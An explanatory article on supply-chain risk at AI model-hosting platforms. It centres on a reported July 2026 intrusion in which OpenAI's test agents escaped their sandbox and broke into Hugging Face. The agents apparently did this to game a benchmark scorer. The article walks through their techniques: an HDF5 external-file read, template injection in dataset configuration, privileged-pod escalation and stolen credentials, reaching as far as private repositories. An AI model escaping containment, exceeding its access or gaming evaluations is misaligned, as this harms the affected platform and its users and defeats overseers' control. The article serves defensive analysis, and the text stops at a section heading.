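# Supply-chain attack risk at AI model-hosting platforms: from uploaded datasets to source control

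## What a model-hosting platform runs, and who trusts it

A model-hosting platform stores, displays and often runs machine-learning models, datasets and small applications that its users upload. Hugging Face is the best known; ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub offer similar services. Users upload the models they train under an account name, and the company that runs the servers has usually never met them. Anyone else can find and download a model, and some platforms let people try it in a browser first.

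The chipmaker NVIDIA, which agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, reported that the platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. A Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), gives the same figure for models but 1 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. NVIDIA's dataset figure is probably out of date, since Hugging Face (2026) had already reported more than 500,000 for 2025. The platform is growing fast. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) counted around 2.1 million models in January 2026. Users created about 2 million new repositories (the folders that hold an upload) in the first ten months of the year, or more than 6,000 a day, which is far too many for staff to read.

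Hugging Face converts, indexes and executes uploaded files on machines that need credentials for other systems, which makes it harder to secure than a platform that only stores files. It also publishes software that other organisations install. A flaw in a component that opens uploads can therefore, in the worst case, expose credentials, then the internal network, then the company's source code, and finally the organisations that install its software.

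### What happens to an upload

Hugging Face keeps models, datasets and applications in separate kinds of repository, so each upload passes through only part of what is described below. An author who publishes a model, its data and a demonstration will encounter all of it.

The platform first stores the uploaded files, records which account sent them and keeps earlier versions. It parses a little text to turn the repository's readme into a web page, but the files are otherwise inert, so a malicious program in storage does no harm until another program opens it.

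Scanners then read the files for known malware, passwords that authors left in by mistake, and suspicious instructions in the kinds of model file that can carry code. They are supposed to parse the files without running anything. Thousands of new models arrive each day, and Siddiq and colleagues consider automated scanning insufficient and manual review impractical at that scale, so passing a scan does not make a stranger's repository trustworthy.

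Dataset preview requires more work from the platform. Visitors to a dataset's page see a table they can search and filter, even if the author uploaded images, audio or text files. To make the table, a component called the dataset processor converts the upload to Parquet, a file format that stores tables column by column. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation*, this conversion is automatic for public datasets under 5GB, while owners of private datasets need a paid account to get it. Larger datasets that are not in Parquet still get a preview of their first 100 rows, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The server prepares responses in advance and stores them in a database so that it can answer queries immediately, according to an older page, Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer*.

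That convenience creates a security risk. When a stranger uploads a dataset, the platform's own machines read it, even if nobody clicks on it. The size limit offers little protection because the platform reads part of even the largest datasets. This processing is supposed only to turn files into tables, but some datasets include a script or configuration file that tells the processor how to interpret them. A processor that follows such instructions may run code that its designers never meant to accept.

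Model inference means feeding an input to a trained model to get an output. The platform, or a cloud company that works with it, loads the model onto a machine with graphics chips and answers requests. Hugging Face sells such hosting, as Fortune reported in *what hugging face means for nvidia* (2026). Whether the host runs the author's code depends on the model. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training produced, and something has to specify how to combine them. Early neural networks used standard layers that a configuration file could describe. Newer designs often include custom parts, such as a new attention mechanism or an unusual way of encoding word order. Siddiq and colleagues explain that developers have to ship Python code with these models because every user would otherwise have to rebuild the design by hand. They examined around 45,000 repositories with custom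 code across five platforms. These are a small share of all models, but anyone who hosts one without rewriting it runs its author's code. A model saved in Python's pickle format can also execute code when a program opens the file.

Hugging Face calls its hosted applications Spaces. An uploader writes a small web program, such as a chatbot or an image editor, and the platform runs it for visitors. Because Spaces exist to run strangers' code, engineers know from the start that they have to contain it. Components meant only to parse data are in some ways harder to secure, because their designers may assume they only handle data and so give them more access and weaker isolation.

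At the last stage, download, the platform again only serves files, and any code runs on the downloader's computer. In transformers, Hugging Face's widely used loading library, the user has to agree to this through a setting called trust_remote_code. When the setting is on, the library fetches Python files from the repository and runs them with the same privileges as any other Python program on that machine.

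### The machinery underneath

When a dataset arrives, the platform queues a job to convert it, and a worker, a process that takes jobs one after another, picks it up. Many workers run at the same time, and a large operator packages each of them in a container, which bundles a process with the libraries it needs and gives it its own view of files and network. Containers use few resources because they share the host machine's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. Sharing a kernel also makes containers less isolated from each other than separate computers are.

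Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running large numbers of containers. A pod is one or more containers that run together, and the machine it runs on is called a node. A cluster is a set of nodes under one control system, which decides where each pod runs and restarts the ones that fail. One node commonly hosts many unrelated pods. Whoever controls the node can generally read the memory and files of all of them, so an intruder gains a great deal by getting from a pod to its node.

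Programs also need identities. A conversion worker has to fetch the upload from storage and write the finished table back, and the storage system has to identify the worker first. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person, with a list of things the program may do. The program usually proves its identity by presenting a secret (a password, key or token). Kubernetes can store secrets and place them inside the pods that need them, where any code running in the pod can usually read them as well.

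Another route to credentials is the cloud provider's metadata service, a network address inside a cloud machine that hands out that machine's temporary credentials. It requires no password, because only software on the machine is supposed to be able to reach it. Engineers like it because they do not have to write keys into files. But if a container on the machine can reach the address, hostile code in the container can collect the machine's credentials too. The security training organisation SANS commented on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face in its Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, and wrote that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" after the intruder got code to run.

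The company's own engineers work separately from the machines that handle uploads, in source control, a system such as GitHub that stores an organisation's code and the history of every change. When an engineer changes the code, a build pipeline (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery) tests the new version, builds it and publishes the result. That result, called an artifact, may be a package that programmers install, a container image or a model file. To publish it, the pipeline needs credentials that the outside world accepts as the company's own, which makes the pipeline one of the most valuable things an intruder could control. The pipeline may also build the container images for the platform's own workers, in which case a change to the code can reach the machines that process uploads.

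### The platform as consumer and supplier

Security writers have never agreed on one definition of a supply-chain attack. In the broad sense, it is any attack that reaches a victim through a less secure supplier. That would include the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, where investigators suspected that the thieves got in with a ventilation contractor's passcodes. In the narrower sense of a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software, or with the process that builds or delivers it, and the victims install the tampered version because they trust its source.

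The standard example of a supply-chain attack is the one on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program many organisations used to manage their networks. In 2020 Russian hackers, whom the US government later identified as the foreign intelligence service SVR, slipped malicious code into Orion's updates, which customers installed as routine maintenance. US agencies estimated that about 18,000 organisations were affected, but confirmed further compromise at fewer than ten government agencies.

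Like SolarWinds, a model-hosting platform supplies software, but its business also requires it to open files from strangers. Hugging Face publishes the libraries that programmers use to load models, and by NVIDIA's count, more than 200,000 companies use models it distributes. An ordinary software vendor can try to keep its build systems well away from untrusted input, but a platform has to accept such input constantly. Its customers' security therefore depends on how well it separates the systems that handle untrusted input from the systems it uses to publish.

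Siddiq and colleagues describe users who trust the platform's interface and default settings, and who are reassured by a high download count or a well-known name. Platform staff rely on contributors to publish safely, while contributors rely on the platform to handle isolation and verification. Users, staff and contributors can therefore each reasonably believe that someone else is doing the checking.

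Much of the concern about malicious models is about a shorter attack, which uses the platform only to reach its users. Siddiq and colleagues describe three versions. In the first, an attacker copies a harmless model, adds hostile code and uploads it as an improvement. In the second, the attacker hijacks a respected author's account and alters the original model. In the third, the attacker tampers with the files on their way to the user, including copies in a cache. In each version, the code runs on the computer of whoever loads the model with the trust setting on. Attackers have used malicious pickle models to steal credentials, and a victim inside a large company may give them a way into its network. But the platform's own systems are untouched, and each new victim has to load the bad model.

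An attack that begins in the dataset processor compromises the platform first. Users can protect themselves from a malicious model by leaving the trust setting off or choosing another author, but neither precaution helps when the platform's own worker opens a malicious file. The setting also doesn't help if the intruder alters the official library, because the user then runs hostile code before any model loads. One malicious repository could target both the platform's workers and the users who download it, but the two attacks differ in blast radius, which is everything an intruder can reach from one compromised component.

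### Four boundaries

To get from an uploaded file to the software that the platform's customers install, an intruder has to cross four boundaries.

1. **Upload to worker.** On one side is a file, and on the other a process that belongs to the platform. The intruder needs some flaw or feature that makes the process execute instructions from the file.
2. **Worker to internal network.** Code on a worker starts out inside a container, with whatever rights that worker has. To go further, the intruder must break out to the node or find credentials that other systems accept. Using access to one system to reach others is called lateral movement.
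3. **Internal network to source control.** The company's code sits behind its own logins, so the intruder needs an identity that the source-control system recognises. Permission to read exposes the code and any secrets that engineers have left in it. Permission to write is far more dangerous.
4. **Source control to published artifacts.** A malicious change still has to get past whatever review the company requires, go through the build pipeline and come out under the company's name. Only then does the breach become a supply-chain attack on other people.

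An intruder does not have to cross these boundaries in order. If a worker has a token for source control, perhaps to fetch a private package, an intruder on that worker can skip the second boundary. An intruder with a stolen publishing credential could bypass the code and its reviewers. The number of boundaries in practice therefore depends on where the credentials are stored, and a diagram is a poor guide to it.

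A defender, however, needs only one of the four to hold, with no way around it, to keep customers safe from tampered software. This is true even if the company has already lost data and has to replace its credentials. In July 2026, an intruder that began with a malicious dataset crossed at least the first two at Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

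## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent running on an unidentified model. It did not yet know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own and had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skill. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, on OpenAI's role: "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent".

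An agent here is a model with tools that let it run commands and act on the results without a person approving each step. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards its public products have, to measure the most a model could do. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents got out of their closed test environment through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards.

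Evidence beyond OpenAI's admission supports the attribution. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents expected its systems to hold solutions to the benchmark and set out to steal them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also conclude that the agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, but give a somewhat different motive. The three researchers, from the AI-safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.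 They estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already knew how to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The researchers' account of the motive is probably better, because Hugging Face did not have the same access to the agents' reasoning. However, they relied on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

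### From a dataset to a worker

Hugging Face and OpenAI have each produced a detailed reconstruction of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July. The company's investigators recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base and matched them against the platform's own logs, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report draws on records of what its agents did. Both reports give times in UTC.

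The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT firm's reading of the July timeline.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents leave OpenAI's test environment and take over a container at an outside cloud company |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance; agents find leaked Hugging Face user tokens |
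| 11 July | 7,677 | File read, code execution, control of a node, 136-key secret object, private network, administrator rights on clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, further credentials, access to source control |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Download of private code, draft pull request, cleanup; Hugging Face cuts off access |

The actions add up to 17,613. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the same total. More than a quarter of the actions took place in the first two days, before the first known leak from a Hugging Face worker, so the total covers the whole campaign and overstates the attack on Hugging Face itself. It also leaves out any actions the investigators could not recover.

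The first recorded action was at 02:28 on 9 July. That day the agents took control of a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was using to host a code-testing application. Modal's own platform was not compromised, but the container gave the agents a machine on the open internet to work from. On 10 July they found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The tokens had write permission, so the agents could upload datasets under those users' accounts.

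At 04:35 on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for large scientific data. An HDF5 file can reference raw data stored in another file, and this one pointed to files on the machine that would process it. Three minutes later, a preview request made a production worker open the dataset and return the contents of those local files as if they were table rows. The worker executed no code from the dataset. *Every credential was a read* (2026), a step-by-step analysis of the July timeline by the security vendor Delinea, reports that the worker returned two files of its own source code and its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Those settings included cloud keys and a database password that never expired.

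The agents had earlier tried to make the worker fetch remote addresses, including the cloud metadata service. Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses blocked every attempt, but it did not apply to local files.

The second way in was a template injection. A field in the dataset's configuration contained template text where a number belonged, and the worker evaluated it, which let the agents run their own commands. The next section explains how such flaws get into dataset processors. OpenAI reports that its agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers, and that a separate HDF5 technique made a worker leak a limited piece of its memory.

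Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, described the entry differently. It named a "remote-code dataset loader" and the template injection as the two routes that ran code. The account of 27 July keeps the template injection but replaces the remote-code loader with the HDF5 file read. Elastic, a maker of security-monitoring software, treats the second version as a clarification of the first, and OpenAI's report gives the same two routes as the second, with times to the minute. The later version is therefore the one to rely on. The correction matters because an operator who acted on the first version might disable dataset scripts and consider the problem solved. A worker that runs no uploaded scripts can still expose its passwords if a data file can specify which local files the worker opens.

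The time of the first code execution is less certain. OpenAI puts the first confirmed command at 16:07 on 11 July. Delinea reports that the agents read a worker's service-account token at 10:10, almost six hours earlier, and the commands it lists for that step also contact the cluster's control system, which a file read alone could not do. The accounts differ similarly for 9 July, when noze reports commands running in the Modal customer's container at 04:01 and OpenAI puts the first at 08:30. OpenAI calls the 16:07 command only the first "known" instance, so its records may start late. The accounts agree that the file read came in the early morning and code execution some hours later.

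### The evening of 11 July

From inside the workers, the agents collected service-account tokens and used the metadata service to get temporary credentials for the underlying nodes. These did not give them full access. According to OpenAI, one agent used such credentials to look up its own node and pod, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets and wider listings.

Other agents got further by using a node's identity to request new tokens for the storage driver, a component that attaches disks to pods. Hugging Face had given that component permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and had no rule against pods with special privileges. At 19:53 the agents started a privileged pod with the node's file system attached, which gave them root, meaning full control of the machine. They then spread to eleven nodes using pods that came back after deletion. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials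 and Overbroad Grants* points out that deleting the pods would not have stopped them.

At 19:59, six minutes after taking over the node, the agents logged in to the internal database behind the dataset viewer, using the password exposed in the worker's environment.

Between 20:23 and 21:32 they read the secrets stored in the cluster. A single production secret object held 136 keys, and one read returned all of them. "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it," Hugging Face wrote, as quoted by Delinea. They may have started reading secrets earlier, since OpenAI records that they found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories at 19:32 and a key to its private network at 20:18.

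The private network connects approved machines, wherever they are, to Hugging Face's internal systems. At 21:23 the agents enrolled a machine of their choosing. Tailscale, which makes the network, has confirmed that an agent used a stolen key. The key was labeled for build automation, and machines that joined with it could reach the internal networks where Hugging Face tests its software.

Accounts of this step use the figure 181 in two different ways. Delinea says that the agents enrolled devices 181 times over the campaign, while noze says that they could reach 181 devices already on the network. The first would measure how often the agents used the key, and the second how much of the company they could reach. Both are secondhand readings of the same timeline, and OpenAI's table of events doesn't include the number, so 181 is not a reliable measure of the damage.

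At 22:43 the agents used another stolen credential, which belonged to an internal connector that brokers access to clusters. Hugging Face had issued one credential for many clusters and admits it was wrong to give that credential administrator rights. The agents became administrators of two clusters within a second and went on to reach most of the others set up the same way.

OpenAI describes a less extensive compromise at this step. It says that around midnight the agents obtained a list of about 54 cluster destinations, administrator-level access to one connected cluster, and a privileged pod in another. Hugging Face's wider estimate deserves more weight because the company could inspect its own clusters and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its losses.

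### 12 and 13 July

On 12 July the agents worked through what they had taken and looked for more. According to OpenAI, they gathered production database credentials, tokens for Hugging Face's messaging system and dozens of keys to outside services from workers in four cloud regions and from Kubernetes secrets. They also searched the company's internal messages. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Swarm traces' outside analysis of scripts that the agents left on public websites, found that they searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their own evaluation.

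One of the stolen secrets was a signing key that Hugging Face's systems use to issue identity tokens. The agents could use it to make valid tokens for themselves. Delinea writes that investigators saw the agents use forged tokens only to read their own private datasets, but OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a security benchmark. OpenAI's account is more credible because it is more specific and admits something against the company's own interest.

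Late that evening, the Modal customer's container, a machine outside Hugging Face, joined the private network. From there the agents listed every code repository that Hugging Face's GitHub App could access. A GitHub App is an identity that GitHub issues to automated programs, and this one had permission to write code and open pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a repository. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 July, the agents downloaded four private repositories.

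Later on 13 July the agents modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request. That was enough to start the repository's build pipeline, which ran code that contacted a network address, a common way to test whether commands are running. The pull request was closed without being merged and its branch was deleted. OpenAI says no release or production deployment followed. The last recorded action was at 14:14, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

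The intrusion therefore spread from the internal network to source control, with read and write access. It did not reach the company's published software, but part of the build pipeline had already run the agents' code without a reviewer's approval.

### What the agents read and what they changed

The agents read a great deal of internal material, including credentials, source code, messages and the dataset viewer's database. Hugging Face says the customer content involved was limited to five datasets, whose names and files suggest that they held challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym. The only customer records involved were operational metadata about searches of the dataset server.

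The agents also posted some of the private data publicly. According to OpenAI, they encrypted a 16 MB CyberGym archive and uploaded it in parts to a public dataset, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI does not say whether those rows were encrypted. It also says an agent read ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset but does not name the dataset, so it is unclear whether it is one of Hugging Face's five.

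The agents created pods in several clusters, enrolled machines in the private network and made new repositories on the platform. Hugging Face reviewed the database's audit log and found no writes, and its network records showed no bulk extraction. According to Delinea, the agents issued every destructive command to the cloud provider as a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out.

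Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to build workflows, according to noze's summary. (A commit is a saved change, and a branch is a separate line of work in a repository.) Yet OpenAI says that its agents modified a private repository and that someone later deleted the branch, and a pull request needs a branch with a change on it. The two accounts are consistent only if the review means that no unauthorised change remained or reached the main code. Delinea interprets the timeline that way, saying that no change made with the write access shipped. Hugging Face also checked its published packages and container images against their expected digests, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, and found that they matched.

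### How far others confirm the account

OpenAI's report supports most of the chain, including both entry routes, the theft of node credentials, root access on at least one production node, the connector credential, the private network and the unmerged pull request. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate "key findings" but does not say which ones. OpenAI and Hugging Face exchanged information during the response, so their accounts are not fully independent, but OpenAI had little to gain by confirming that its models stole four repositories.

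Other evidence comes from what the agents left in public. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 artifacts from public repositories. *Swarm traces* decodes more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads, which Hugging Face confirmed matched material from its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues used transcripts to corroborate the number of agents and their purpose, but they did not see OpenAI's report before its publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

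Hugging Face is the only source for several precise figures, including the 136 keys in one object and the eleven nodes. It is also the only source for the findings that matter most to its customers: that the agents reached no customer content beyond the five datasets, did not write to the database, and left the public models, datasets, Spaces and packages untouched. OpenAI can partly support the last finding because it found no merge or release in its agents' activity, but it cannot confirm what Hugging Face's systems contain. In late July noze noted that no independent forensic examination had confirmed Hugging Face's account. Later outside studies examined the agents' traces and reasoning, which are good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence that they left everything else untouched.

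Customers who want to know whether the platform's packages were safe that week still have to rely mostly on Hugging Face's word. There is no particular reason to doubt it. The company published its own configuration mistakes in unusual detail, and it probably would not have disclosed that one credential gave administrator rights across its clusters if it were trying to minimise the incident.

### Repairs

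Hugging Face announced most of its repairs on 16 July and added the change to the metadata service in the later timeline:

- It closed the routes in dataset processing that had let uploaded data run code.
- It removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised nodes.
- It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, including the signing key, and began replacing other secrets as a precaution.
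- It blocked access to the cloud metadata service from all pods.
- It tightened admission control, the check that a cluster makes before it starts a pod.
- It changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. During the attack, which ran over a weekend, its tools had produced warnings but had not ranked them highly enough.

Delinea considers blocking metadata access the most valuable single step for breaking the attack chain, because the agents turned node credentials into an identity that the cluster accepted. Delinea sells credential-management products, but this fix is a configuration change that requires no purchase. It would not have protected the database, whose password was in the worker's environment. Stricter admission control addresses a later step, in which the agents used a privileged pod to gain access to their first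 node.

The company also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Copies of stolen Hugging Face keys stayed on public websites until at least September, when the Swarm traces team found them. The keys no longer worked by then because Hugging Face had revoked them in July.

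## How dataset processors turn uploaded data into running code

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through the dataset processor, once with a data file and once with a line of configuration. Neither was a program in the ordinary sense. Both worked because a loader that turns files into tables also opens other files, interprets settings and calls decoding libraries, and the uploader can influence all of this.

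### From upload to preview

Hugging Face's processor is the back end of its publicly documented dataset viewer. According to the viewer's *DEVELOPER GUIDE*, the main website sends a webhook, an automatic message from one system to another, whenever somebody creates, updates or deletes a dataset. A deletion clears the stored results, while a new or changed dataset adds a job to a queue without needing an employee's approval.

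Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* lists three kinds of job:

- **Splits.** The worker finds out which subsets and splits the dataset has, and creates a further job for each split. (A split is a portion set aside for one purpose, such as training or testing.)
- **First rows.** The worker fetches the first 100 rows for the preview.
- **Parquet.** The worker downloads the dataset, converts it to Parquet and publishes the result on the site.

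Operators can limit how many jobs run for each user, which stops one uploader from filling the queue but doesn't restrict what a single job can do.

The worker reads the dataset's configuration, a block of settings in the readme file that names the subsets and specifies which files belong to each. A loader then chooses a parser for the file type, opens the files and turns their contents into rows. This is easy for a CSV file, which is mostly comma-separated text, but images, recordings and scientific arrays need specialised decoders. The worker stores its results in the cache that the website reads from, though searches and requests for rows further down the dataset still run on demand.

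The preview can also expose information to the uploader, because it displays whatever the loader reads as data. An uploader who can make the worker open a file it shouldn't can read that file on the dataset's page.

### Loading scripts

Some datasets come in formats that no general loader can open, or need several files joined before the rows make sense. Hugging Face's datasets library, which programmers and the viewer's workers use to load data, once let dataset authors handle these cases with a loading script, a Python program in the repository with the same name as the dataset. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) explains that the library ran this script by default when somebody loaded the dataset.

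A loading script can be dangerous even without a bug, because it can do anything the process running it can do, including reading files, contacting servers and starting other programs.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often people abused dataset loading scripts. For more than three months they ran a scanner called MalHug on a copy of Hugging Face that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, keeps on its own servers. The copy held 176,386 accessible datasets, of which 6,578 (3.7%) had a loading script. The scanner searched each script for calls that malware often needs, such as those that run commands or contact a network. It then traced how information moved through the code to find, for example, scripts that read system details and send them to an outside server. It also compared the code with known malicious patterns, and researchers reviewed the results by hand.

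Nine of the scripts examined were malicious, or about one in 730. One closed the victim's Chrome browser, decrypted the stored passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. Another sent out the user's name and details of the operating system and running programs.

Searching for risky calls would not have been a reliable way to detect malicious scripts by itself. Zhao and colleagues list 679 such calls in dataset scripts, and two-thirds of them are to getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up a property by name. They found no malicious use of it. The count of nine scripts is probably too low, because the researchers had no collection of known malicious datasets to test how many the scanner missed. However, they classed some of the malicious code they found across models and datasets as proofs of concept that did no direct harm.

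Both of those scripts targeted the person who downloads the dataset. The viewer's workers also processed datasets that contained scripts, until Hugging Face turned the viewer off for those datasets. In a forum thread titled *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, someone replying for the company explained that "some people were abusing it" and advised dataset authors to remove the script and upload the data in a supported format such as CSV or Parquet.

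Version 4.0.0 of the library, released in July 2025, removed support for loading scripts, along with the trust_remote_code setting that users had needed to run them. The motive was probably the same as for the viewer. Many older datasets stopped loading. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user who could no longer open a standard language dataset was directed to a copy without a script. In another thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, the suggested workaround was to install an older version of the library, which also restores the risk on the user's own computer.

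Dataset authors lose little from the change, because they can still run their conversion code on their own computers and upload the finished table. The code runs nowhere else, and the platform receives only rows and columns.

In its first disclosure of the July 2026 case, Hugging Face blamed a remote-code loader, but by then the library had not included one for a year. This is another reason to prefer the company's later account, although a platform's workers do not always run the latest release.

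### Data files that refer to other files

The ordinary purpose of the HDF5 feature behind the July file read is to avoid copying large amounts of data. If a laboratory's instrument has already written terabytes of raw readings, a new HDF5 file can refer to them instead of duplicating them. When a program reads the values, the HDF5 library opens the file that holds them and returns its contents as if they were stored in the new one.

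This is harmless on a scientist's own computer, since the scientist could open the second file anyway, but on a platform's worker a stranger chooses the file name and the platform's process opens it. Security engineers call such a process a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of somebody who has none.

A scan for malicious code would not flag such a file, because it contains no code. The worker follows a reference, reads some bytes and puts them in a table, as the format's designers intended.

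Hugging Face's *Releases* show that the datasets library gained HDF5 support after version 4.0.0. So the company removed one feature that gave uploaders control over the worker, then added a format with another. A reviewer who checked only whether the new format could run code would probably have approved it.

A loader can remove the risk by refusing references to outside files. HDF5 has at least three features that create them: external storage, links to objects in other HDF5 files, and virtual datasets assembled from several files. The library lets a program check for all of them before it reads any values. A ban would affect few honest authors, because a reference to a file on the author's disk stops working once the dataset is uploaded, and an author who uploads both files can merge them first.

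Archives such as ZIP files raise a similar problem when a worker unpacks them. Each entry has a name, and a program that uses the name as a path without checking it may write the entry outside the intended folder. OpenAI lists "archive-based arbitrary-write testing" among its research model's actions during the intrusion, but does not report whether it worked.

### Why the list of web addresses did not help

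The datasets library's allowlist of web addresses had stopped the agents' earlier attempts, but it did not stop the file read. According to Delinea, the allowlist failed because it controlled the network path and the attack had moved to the file system.

The allowlist checked an address only when the library was about to fetch something from the web, and blocked the fetch if the address was not a permitted source. An HDF5 file in the uploader's own repository passes this check because the platform's own storage is permitted. The loader then gives the file to the HDF5 library, which reads the name of a second file from it and opens that second file through the operating system. The allowlist doesn't check the second file because opening it involves no web request.

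The fix depends on where the file name was stored. noze says the dataset's configuration pointed to local paths, whereas OpenAI attributes the read to external storage, a feature of the HDF5 file itself. If OpenAI is right, checking the paths in the configuration would have missed it too.

A stricter allowlist would not have helped either, because the allowlist controlled only which web addresses one part of the library could contact. The platform needed to restrict each job to reading its own upload. The allowlist could do that only if every outside resource were on the web and every request went through that part of the library.

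Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation says that a system should check every access to every object. This is difficult in a dataset loader because a worker can reach files and network addresses by so many routes. It can reach a local file through a path in the configuration, a symbolic link (a file that points to another), a reference inside a data file, or a URL for the local disk. It can reach a forbidden network address through a redirect from a permitted one, or through a decoding library that makes its own requests. Each new format may add another route, and the person who adds the format may not know that the allowlist exists.

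The check is more dependable at the operating system level, because every library has to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection. If the worker's process can access only the folder that holds the current upload, an attempt to read a password file will fail regardless of which library makes it or what triggered it. This requires a sandbox, which a later section covers. Checks in the loader are still worth having because they reject bad uploads early and with a clear error message, but the platform shouldn't depend on them alone.

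Delinea argues that the file read deserves more attention than the template injection. In July, though, the agents needed to run commands on the workers to take over the underlying machines, so the file read could not have replaced the template injection.

### Configuration fields evaluated as templates

A template is text with gaps that a program fills in, such as a form letter with a space for the customer's name. Jinja2, a popular template engine for Python, also allows the gaps to contain small expressions that can do arithmetic or look up an object's properties. This is convenient when the website's own programmers write the templates and visitors supply only the names. Template injection occurs when an outsider gets to write the template.

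The July case involved fsspec, a Python library that lets programs read files in the same way wherever they are stored. One of its features uses a descriptor, a list that gives the location of each piece of a large dataset by file, number of bytes to skip (the offset) and number of bytes to read. A big scientific archive may have hundreds of thousands of pieces at regular intervals. Instead of listing them all, an author can write one rule with an expression in place of the number, and the software generates the list.

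That shortcut makes sense when a researcher is describing an archive to a colleague, but on the worker it let anyone who could upload a dataset put an expression in a field meant for a number. OpenAI reports that Jinja2 evaluated the expression without a sandbox.

A harmless example shows the difference between evaluating a field and reading it. Suppose the useful data begins 4,096 bytes into a 1,000,000-byte file, and the configuration has a field for this offset.

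| Value in the field | Loader that evaluates templates | Loader that requires a valid whole number |
|---|---|---|
| The number 4096 | Uses 4096 | Uses 4096 |
| A template expression that multiplies 64 by 64 | Runs the expression, then uses 4096 | Rejects it as text |
| The number −1 | Passes it on | Rejects it as negative |
| The number 9000000 | Passes it on | Rejects it as beyond the end of the file |

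Both loaders handle the legitimate value in the first row correctly, so ordinary testing would not distinguish them. In the second row the template loader again produces 4096 and the dataset loads normally, but the platform's machine has now run an expression written by a stranger. This expression only did a multiplication, but another could start from any object accessible to the template and follow its properties until it reached a function that runs commands. Rohit Hatagale, of the security company SecureLayer7, describes this as a general hazard of machine-learning data loaders. He recommends turning off evaluation and external references, and parsing files in a sandbox.

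Checking that the result is a number would not make the template loader safe, because any harmful expression would already have run by the time of the check. The expression in the second row would also pass. Searching the text for suspicious words is not much better, because the same lookup can be written in many ways. Jinja2's sandboxed mode blocks the most dangerous lookups, but researchers have escaped it more than once, so it is at best a stopgap.

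The strict loader avoids the problem because it never evaluates the field. It uses the configuration parser to read a whole number, and stops if the value isn't a whole number or falls outside the limits. The parser must also be safe. Python's usual library for YAML, a common configuration format, has an unsafe mode that can build arbitrary program objects, and Zhao and colleagues classify calls to the library's loading function as risky.

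Dataset authors could describe regularly spaced offsets without templates by supplying a starting point, an interval and a count, all as whole numbers. For example, a start of 0, an interval of 4,096 and a count of 3 give offsets of 0, 4,096 and 8,192. The loader does the arithmetic with its own code, so the uploader controls only the numbers. If a dataset needs a more complicated pattern, its author can generate the full list of offsets before uploading.

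Similar mistakes occur outside dataset processors. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a model-conversion function that did not properly check a user-supplied string before using it to execute Python code. Pluto Security's *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* traces another flaw to a setting most users never change, which determines how a model computes attention.

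### Memory errors in decoders

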